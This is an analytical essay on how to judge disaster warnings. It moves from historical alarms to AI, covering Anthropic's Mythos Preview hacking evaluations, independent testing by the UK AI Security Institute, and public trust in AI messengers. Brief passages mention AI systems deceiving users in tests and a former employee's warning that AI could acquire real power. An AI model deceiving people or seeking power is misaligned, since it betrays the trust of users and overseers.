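The four false alarms were mostly reasonable when officials acted on them. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918–1919, and one of them died. No new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole country, and about 40 million people had received it when the programme stopped because of a rare nerve disorder that was more common among the vaccinated. A consumer group had called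 everyone alarmist, and it was right that no epidemic would come, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that officials over-reacted given what scientists knew. It was less reasonable to ignore a committee member who suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer.

Saccharin shows that laboratory data can also mislead. The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that it causes the cancer through a mechanism specific to rats.

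### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the hardest of the 88 cases to classify. Critics of the alarm argue that public fear after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped the United States from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. They have a strong point about fossil fuels, because coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution.

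Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline began earlier and was mostly about money. By late 1975, American utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, as borrowing costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. They also note that serious accidents did happen, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and that the official risk estimate of 1975 left out human error. All of this may be true, but construction costs don't make a warning about radiation more accurate. Warnings that a reactor could fail catastrophically were right, but the claim that nuclear power was more dangerous than the alternatives was probably wrong, and the same person often made both.

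### Why the record misleads

People remember overstated warnings as fears of technology but think of accurate ones differently. They rarely cite asbestos as an example of Victorian technophobia, although a Victorian inspector warned about it, because they now regard it as a poison. They seldom discuss ozone depletion because governments acted and averted much of the harm, as repairs before 2000 may have done for the millennium bug. The cases people still cite as fears of technology are mostly the funny ones, including at least one that apparently never happened.

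Writers who admire people who give warnings make the opposite mistake. Suppose that 1,000 experts each predict a different disaster and 20 of the disasters occur. Somebody who looks only at those 20 disasters will find an ignored expert who predicted each one, and will miss that 98 percent of the experts were wrong. A reader commenting on The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* made the same point, saying he could set up a blog for every major city, forecast a slump in each, and be right about a few.

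He was answering an article by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief whose warnings about al-Qaida went unheeded before September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and R.P. Eddy try to work out in advance which predictions of disaster deserve attention. Their case studies, which include Hurricane Katrina, Fukushima and the financier Bernie Madoff's fraud, are all disasters that somebody predicted.

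### What separated the sound warnings from the unsound

Clarke and Eddy judge a warning under four headings: the person who gives it, the people who must act on it, the issue, and the critics. Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning is the most important. He described a true Cassandra as a recognised expert who works from data and has usually never predicted a disaster before. He asks whether the critics dispute the data or reject the warning out of hand, and whether anybody pays them. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that people with a sound warning show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

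Many of the 24 factors, however, concern why officials ignore a warning rather than whether it is accurate. The list in Garber (2017), *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, includes a threat that has never happened before, officials who can't follow the technical argument, and a warner with an off-putting personality, all of which would also fit a crank's warning. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, complains that thousands of competent people warn that some company is in trouble, and that the criteria don't identify which one was right. He tried the criteria on several other warnings and kept getting "a firm 'maybe'".

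Applying the more useful features to the historical cases gives a mixed result as well.

| Warning | Mechanism | Harm already observed | Specialists at the time | Who gained from doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1898 | Partly understood | Sick workers | Few had looked | Manufacturers |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Known poison | Dead workers, but no proof for the public | Divided | Car, oil and chemical companies |
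| Comic books, 1954 | Vague | Patients' stories | Divided | Publishers |
| CFCs, 1974 | Detailed | None | Divided | Chemical companies |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Unknown in people | Tumours in rats | Concerned, later reassured | Makers of diet products |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Stated, then answered | None | Nearly all unworried | The laboratory |

In every row, someone gained from doubt, so a motive to dismiss a warning doesn't show whether the warning was sound. Observed harm is a slightly better guide, though the CFC warning was right without any. Agreement among specialists helps most when nearly all of them agree and can explain why, as with the collider. When they are divided, the warning may be right or wrong.

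Perhaps a better guide is whether concern grew or shrank as people investigated. Concern about lead and asbestos grew as researchers measured more, while concern about saccharin shrank. Ross Anderson became less worried about the millennium bug after checking his university's systems. The rule fails for ozone, though, because anyone following the official estimates would have been least worried in 1984, just before the discovery of the ozone hole was published.

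### How closely AI resembles the old cases

Different warnings about AI resemble different past fears. The worry that chatbots will spoil children's minds is much like earlier worries about radio and comic books, which is some reason to be cautious about accepting it, though similar worries about social media may yet prove right. Fraud and break-ins to computer networks are more like railway accidents. They already happen, people can count them, and the sensible argument is about how much to spend on preventing them.

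The closest comparisons for extinction are the fears that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere and that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. In both cases, physicists could describe exactly how the disaster would happen and show that it wouldn't, and nearly all of them agreed before the bomb was tested or the collider was switched on. AI researchers have no comparable proof or consensus. In a late 2023 survey of almost 2,800 of them, the median probability given to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 percent. They worry that very capable systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. That mechanism is clearer than Wertham's theory of comic books but much less precise than Molina and Rowland's ozone chemistry.

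The interests involved are also unusual. Companies that sold lead and asbestos denied the danger, while some heads of AI companies have signed a warning about their own technology. The AI case therefore doesn't simply repeat the lead one, but sceptics can point to a motive behind the warning.

Clarke and Eddy's example of a living Cassandra is the climate scientist James Hansen, who thinks the sea could rise by several metres within as little as 50 years. When they asked other experts about him, none said that his data were wrong, but his critics said he was making leaps of faith. Clarke counts this in Hansen's favour, but it is fair to object to a leap beyond the data. Critics of AI extinction warnings often make the same objection. They accept that today's systems sometimes deceive their users in tests, but doubt that this shows what a superintelligence would do.

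## Warnings from people with something to gain

The people who know most about a new AI system usually work for the company that sells it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement frightened some people, while others took it for an advertisement. They could do so without knowing anything about software, just by noticing that the warning came from the company that made the model.

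Psychologists have long known that a speaker's interests affect how people receive a message. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read arguments about the power of the courts attributed to a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal changed hardly any minds when he argued for weaker courts, as anyone would expect him to, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

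Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two reasons a listener may distrust a speaker. The speaker may have a distorted picture of the facts (knowledge bias), or may know the facts but be unwilling to report them (reporting bias). Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech persuaded them more, and they thought the politician less biased, when his background or audience had led them to expect a pro-business speech.

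Critics suspect AI companies of both biases. Marcus, who grants that Anthropic's staff are sincere but doubts their insight, suspects something like knowledge bias, while Sacks suspects reporting bias. The experiments also suggest that an executive who calls his own product dangerous should be very persuasive, like the criminal who wants stronger courts, but only if listeners think he is speaking against his interest. Listeners who think danger attracts investors will hear the same warning as a boast, as self-serving as the criminal's request for weaker courts.

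### How large the discount should be

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. The company that built the model would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real. Because warnings bring it attention, it would also warn 60 percent of the time if the danger were not real. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so after a warning

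odds of danger = 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6

The company's warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. An independent evaluator would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 8 percent of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so its warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 percent. The evaluator misses real dangers more often than the company does, but its warning is worth more only because it seldom gives a false alarm.

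The table adds a company that warns and also withholds its product, which it would do less often in either case.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Company that also withholds the product | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Independent evaluator | 80% | 8% | 53% | 2% |

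In the last column, the company's silence looks almost as reassuring as the evaluator's, but only because this imaginary company is so eager to warn. Real companies also have reasons to hide dangers, such as lawsuits and regulation, so their silence is less reassuring.

Most of the argument about company warnings is about the 60 percent, the chance that a company would issue a warning even if the danger weren't real. A listener who thinks the figure is 90 percent should ignore the warning, and one who thinks it is 9 percent should trust the company as much as the evaluator. Neither should become less worried after hearing the warning, though plenty of people seem to. That would make sense only if the company were more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones.

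### Does danger sell?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that advertises a technology by repeating its makers' claims about its power. Vinsel's targets were mostly academics and journalists, who in his view accepted companies' claims that a technology would change the world and merely described the change as bad instead of good. Commentators now use the idea against AI companies themselves, which is a harsher charge because it implies that the companies are exaggerating on purpose.

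Serazio, a professor of communication, makes the charge fairly gently. The most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, he argues, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. An AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle a few work emails. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, pictures the boy who cried wolf selling shares in "Wolf Inc." to venture capitalists, and borrows the phrase "business negging" from the Bloomberg writer Matt Levine. (Negging is insulting somebody in order to attract them.)

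Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which don't fit his argument well. In their own advertising, AI companies promise help with tasks such as organizing a book club. Talk of doom could still be aimed at investors, but nobody seems to have measured whether it raises the price they will pay for shares.

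The other version of the charge is about regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, starts with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the evidence that smoking was harmful, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by diverting attention from proven harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, to a future catastrophe that only they can prevent. In his account, policy documents on AI risk from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later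 she was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril shows that the agenda changed, but he has less evidence about why. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the documents he compares, and would have changed the agenda even without a deliberate strategy. His best example of bad faith is Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter of March 2023 and started an AI company the same year. But academics signed that letter too. The AI Act also passed in 2024 with extra duties for makers of the most powerful models, which would be an odd result if the strategy was to escape regulation. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed a story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan.

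Sacks's complaint is nearly the opposite. After Jack Clark, an Anthropic executive, published an essay in 2025 about "appropriate fear" of AI, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Ingram reports. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets control of the rules meant for it, and the idea here is that big companies welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

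Kayser-Bril thinks warnings produce too little regulation, and Sacks thinks they produce too much. These views are compatible if companies want light rules on present harms and heavy rules on newcomers. But a theory of motive that fits both more regulation and less is a weak test of anyone's honesty.

One reply to both charges is that a warning can serve its speaker and still be true. Serazio and Ingram both accept this. Ingram thinks Anthropic sometimes goes overboard in selling its models but may also be right about the danger. He adds that people who cite the boy who cried wolf tend to forget that the wolf does come in the end. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick has the same conflict of interest, and the sensible response is to have someone else try the lock.

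Withholding a product also costs money, though how much depends on the case. A company that only wanted attention could have sold the model and let customers show what it could do.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that AI could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said its Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other models to have such abilities before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It shared the model with eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software so that they could repair the flaws first.

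Like OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, the announcement gave no probability for the severe outcome. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a 244-page technical account of the model, the first that Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source software groups. But free use costs the seller only the computing behind it, and the participants would later pay $25 for every million tokens they put in and $125 for every million they got out. (A token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word.) Anthropic was giving up the mass market but keeping very valuable customers, since the participants included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

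On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that this came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. The public version had safeguards that refused high-risk requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and in most cases passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic said that at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered them.

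That matches the plan Anthropic described in April, which was to release such models once it had better safeguards, but the timing is uncomfortable. On 22 May the company wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like this, and 18 days later it was confident in its own. Perhaps the work was nearly finished in May. But the public had only the company's word that its safeguards had become strong enough, and sceptics seem to have discounted that claim by about the right amount.

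A nine-week delay is a real loss but not a ruinous one. In the invented example, it should move a listener some way from the first row of the table towards the second. Stronger evidence in Anthropic's favour is that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also found hundreds of serious flaws, and Anthropic had sold it in the ordinary way two months earlier. A company that warned of danger whether or not it existed would have withheld that model too.

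### Was the model really better?

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about the war with Iran to call the decision a "terrifying warning sign", and the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve held an emergency meeting with bankers. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, responded with quotations from 1995 that sounded just as frightening. They were about SATAN, a network security testing tool that did none of the terrible things people expected.

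The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote the most detailed of the early objections, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, which argued that the model's abilities were not new. He wrote that researchers had found in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit most of the known flaws they showed it, and that several cheap public models had found the same flaws Anthropic was boasting about. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a well-known test, against 66.6 for Opus 4.6, which he called solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say until somebody independent has checked it.

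He was right that the ability had been growing for years, and Friedman's readers could easily have missed that. His argument from the test scores is weaker, because a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent cuts failures by about half, and scores near the top of a test leave little room to measure further improvement.

The evidence about cheap models was much weaker than it looked. It came from AISLE, a startup with its own AI security product. As a reader pointed out under Newport's article, AISLE had handed the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs in which nearly all the code was fine. AISLE described its results as an upper limit on what the small models could do alone. It also argued, less convincingly, that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them. Newport also counted the experiment twice, because the other executive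 he cited was quoting AISLE's results.

AISLE stood to gain if people believed that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's claims because of its motive should have discounted AISLE's for the same reason, but few of the sceptics who repeated AISLE's findings did.

By then, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had independently tested Mythos Preview. AISI is a government research body that sells no AI models and had been testing their hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* came out within about a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete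 the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI acknowledged that its network had no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected target. The model also failed a second simulation. On 14 April 2026, the blogger Simon Willison interpreted the results as support for Anthropic's claims. They supported the claim about the model's ability but gave much less evidence about its danger.

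In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, and it completed both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded even the faster trend.

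Part of the disagreement arose because some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. People who saw them reasonably thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and put the finished version roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

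Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also separates two skills that the April announcement had treated as one: finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to make a program do something it shouldn't. Most of the tests measured exploitation, and there the improvement was plain. The public evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the organisations had also just received a great deal of free computing to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing.

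curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offered a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there. One was real, and minor. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems of a more advanced kind than earlier tools had.

Newport and the other sceptics had good reason to doubt the claim most newspapers repeated, that Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws. But they were wrong that it was just a better-tuned Opus 4.6, because it was far better at exploiting the flaws it found.

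### Counting the flaws

Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave figures for the company's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 90.6 percent were real and that 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

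That is 1,094 confirmed serious flaws. If the checked ones were typical, the full number would be nearly 3,900, so the April claim of "thousands" was probably true. Among the partners, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 serious flaws and thought the model gave fewer false alarms than human testers.

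Of 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had been fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, called the project a fantastic PR move and thought there was something fishy about the data. He objected that Anthropic refused to release details and just said "trust us". Anthropic had an ordinary reason for some of this secrecy, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers, but its evidence was still private. Schneier went too far when he declared that the model was no better than others at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know that without the missing data either.

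Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, later reviewed Anthropic's published list of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that almost five months after the launch, the total had grown to 26,153 findings. The list recorded 202 of them as fixed, while Anthropic's summary page gave 421 fixes. Of the flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

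Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than it had fixed, and wondered whether the claimed accuracy of about 91 percent was right. His numbers aren't enough to tell. Withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 9 percent of the list, roughly what 91 percent accuracy would predict, but most of the rest were still waiting for an answer. His complaint about the ratings is stronger, because the April headline depended on the word "serious" and the model had rated its own findings.

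### Did the danger follow?

Anthropic's forecast that others would soon catch up came true within weeks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's company network test, and AISI concluded that the gains weren't limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 had gone on sale and no catastrophe had followed. That is fair evidence against the immediate disaster that Friedman's readers might have expected, but weak evidence against the warning that the effects "could be severe".

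The record of actual attacks is mixed. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates in September, but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had still not seen such a rise, though their chief warned of an unprecedented one in the coming months.

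Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the attackers relied largely on freely available tools and cheap open models. This harm from AI hacking is real, but it differs from the one Anthropic described in April because the attackers used old, unfixed flaws and needed only a model much weaker than Mythos Preview.

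It is too early to say whether Project Glasswing prevented any harm. If defenders repair the flaws first, the warning will look like a false alarm, as the millennium bug did. This time, though, someone is keeping a list of the flaws, even if it is untidy.

### Having somebody else try the lock

In August OpenAI, much like Anthropic, warned of a possible shift in the hacking abilities of its next models. Under its safety rules a model counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower.

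AISI checked this on a harder simulation, called Zero Energy, which it had built in consultation with the NCSC. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten, and AISI had not planted any way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of OpenAI's new models broke into it in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, there were again no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI still concluded that the results supported a Critical rating.

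A listener who gave OpenAI's warning almost no weight in August should give AISI's finding a good deal of weight in December, even though the two say much the same thing. This is partly because AISI doesn't sell AI and partly because it reports when models fail. It said that Mythos Preview got stuck in April and that GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on Zero Energy. A "yes" is stronger evidence when it comes from an evaluator that sometimes answers "no". A company could gain some of the same credibility by publishing, for each model it releases, the dangerous things the model could not do.

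Independent evaluation has weaknesses too. An institute whose job is to look for dangers has some interest in finding them, though much less than a company has in selling shares. It also relies on companies to provide access to unreleased models and switch off their safeguards, so a company that expects an unwelcome result might decline the evaluation. AISI measures what a model can do in a simulation, so people still have to work out how much harm will follow.

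The order of publication also matters. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a polished website and a list of famous partners, and most people had already made up their minds by the time AISI published its more careful report. If AISI had published first, critics would have had a much harder time calling the news an advertisement. They would have had to argue about the points that deserved debate, the 3 successes in 10 attempts and the lack of defenders.

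## Which messengers are trusted

Outside testers can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but nobody can test whether AI will drive humanity extinct. People who hear that warning mostly have to decide whom to believe. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* quotes researchers who think that citizens only partly understand science in general, so they have to trust scientists even though doing so is risky.

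### What trust consists of

Listeners judge a messenger's competence, honesty and values. Values matter because a knowledgeable, honest expert may still accept a risk that the listener would refuse.

The psychologists Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle, who study how people perceive risk, distinguish confidence, an expectation based on past performance, from trust, a willingness to rely on someone whose values seem close to one's own. People have confidence in a lift that has always worked, and they trust a friend with a secret. Confidence needs a track record, and nobody can have one in predicting human extinction, so whether people believe a warning about it depends heavily on whether the speaker seems to share their values.

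Trust also matters most when people know little about a hazard. In a study published in 2000, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate a range of hazards. For the unfamiliar ones, people who trusted the authorities in charge saw less risk and more benefit. For the hazards they knew well, trust made no significant difference. These are correlations, and the influence can run the other way. In a study of British attitudes to genetically modified food, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found signs that people distrusted the regulators because they already disliked the food. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction by AI is a silly idea may decide that a person who warns of it is a fraud.

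In surveys for *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), American adults rated scientists in different fields separately on competence, trustworthiness and values. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable.

| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
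| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |

People think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists, but rate them lower on trustworthiness and values, where the gap is about twice as wide. Researchers who respond to distrust by listing their qualifications are therefore mostly defending their competence, which people already accept.

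People tend to think a hazard is worse when they distrust those in charge of it, and to discount a message when they distrust the messenger. An AI executive who warns about AI is both in charge of the hazard and the messenger, so a listener who thinks he is a liar may fear his technology more but give less weight to what he says about it. This would help explain why so many Americans in 2026 worry about AI and also distrust the people who run AI companies.

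### Whom people trust about AI

Most polls find that people trust independent scientists most and company executives little. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54 percent trusted independent scientists a lot or some, compared with 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. Only 13 percent trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34 percent did not trust them at all. Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the sponsors of the network's annual gala, so hostility from the network is unlikely to explain the executives' low ratings.

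In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of respondents said they had little or no trust in AI company leaders, including 45 percent of respondents who had none. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Younger adults are at least as harsh. In August a CNBC poll asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft scored highest, at 35 percent (Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has warned about AI for years, got 24 percent (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). Some respondents may not have known who he was, but his warnings have evidently not made him look unusually trustworthy.

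Pollsters have asked less often whom people would believe about safety, but Bryson Gillette did in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute. The most trusted sources of guidance included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One person in five trusted nobody, including 26 percent of those who knew most about what current AI can do. People who knew least trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

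Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which people considered "someone like me" about twice as likely to tell the truth about AI as a chief executive or government leader. People may mostly be looking for someone with no reason to mislead them, rather than someone with expertise, since a person like themselves probably knows little about AI.

Most of this order is older than the AI debate. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, an Australian study, covered the risks of materials engineered at a tiny scale. It found that 24 percent of the public had low trust in scientists to keep them safe, compared with 56 percent for journalists and 75 percent for politicians. Most people in most countries also trust scientists in general, according to *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, which surveyed 71,922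 people.

Accurate warnings about AI are harder to get across because the most trusted people often have the least access to new models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the big laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance. University researchers are independent partly because no company pays them, but for the same reason they may not know what the next model can do.

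People who use AI several times a day, about 18 percent of adults in the Morning Consult poll, are an exception to this distrust. They would trust an AI chief executive's judgement on how to regulate AI over that of their member of Congress, by 44 percent to 34. Americans as a whole preferred the member of Congress by 34 percent to 26, and 40 percent weren't sure.

### How the parties moved apart

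In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans saw about the same amount of risk in AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On a five-point scale, 48.7 percent of Democrats, 49.5 percent of independents and 47.0 percent of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings. Walter and colleagues had found a similarly small political divide in February 2025, when political ideology explained about 2 percent of the variation in people's views of AI scientists, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists.

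In the Economist/YouGov poll from late September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious." The two surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain why the partisan gap was 2 points in one and 24 in the other.

One explanation is party cues, the signals that leaders send their supporters about what people like them think. The timing fits, since Trump dismissed the warnings within a week of Coxon's resignation and YouGov began interviewing a few days later. But the parties may already have been diverging. In May, Axios (2026) reported that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Democrats did. John Gerzema, chief executive of the polling firm Harris, said that every AI company in its survey except Anthropic had shifted to the right, after a decade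 in which Big Tech had been seen as progressive.

A messenger can lose trust by taking a political side, as an experiment unrelated to AI shows. In 2020 the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that learning about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal and, by a smaller amount, in American scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust in scientists barely changed. A warning about AI that becomes associated with one party could likewise reduce trust in researchers who never mentioned politics. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, took up Coxon's warning the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development. But the Republican senator Ted Cruz also called the risks "dangerous and frightening", so Republicans heard more than one message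 from their own side.

The partisan gap might also depend on who is in power. CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. People who trust the president to handle a danger can rate it as less serious even if they think the technology is just as powerful. If this explains the gap, it should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, whereas a gap caused by lasting party identity would stay the same. Trump's remarks probably widened the gap, but only a survey that interviewed the same people before and after them could show by how much.

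### Coxon's thread

Coxon, who is 27, posted seven messages on X on 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that makes itself better, and were "gambling with our lives". He said executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private, and that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He thought a remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving the models.

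Marcus thought the most important part of the thread was Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs, and confirmation came quickly. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied with his estimate in 83 minutes. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from other people who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

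### The attacks on his standing

Some critics used Coxon's employment record to attack his competence. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Axios called him a low-level employee of four months. These descriptions are consistent with his own claim of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, most of which he spent at OpenAI. But the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) referred to "3 years of working at the lab", as if he had spent them all at Anthropic. Readers who later learned that he had been there only months could easily think he had lied.

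A better objection is that he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text, and not on safety. This should make listeners trust his forecasts somewhat less, but it has little bearing on what he heard colleagues say.

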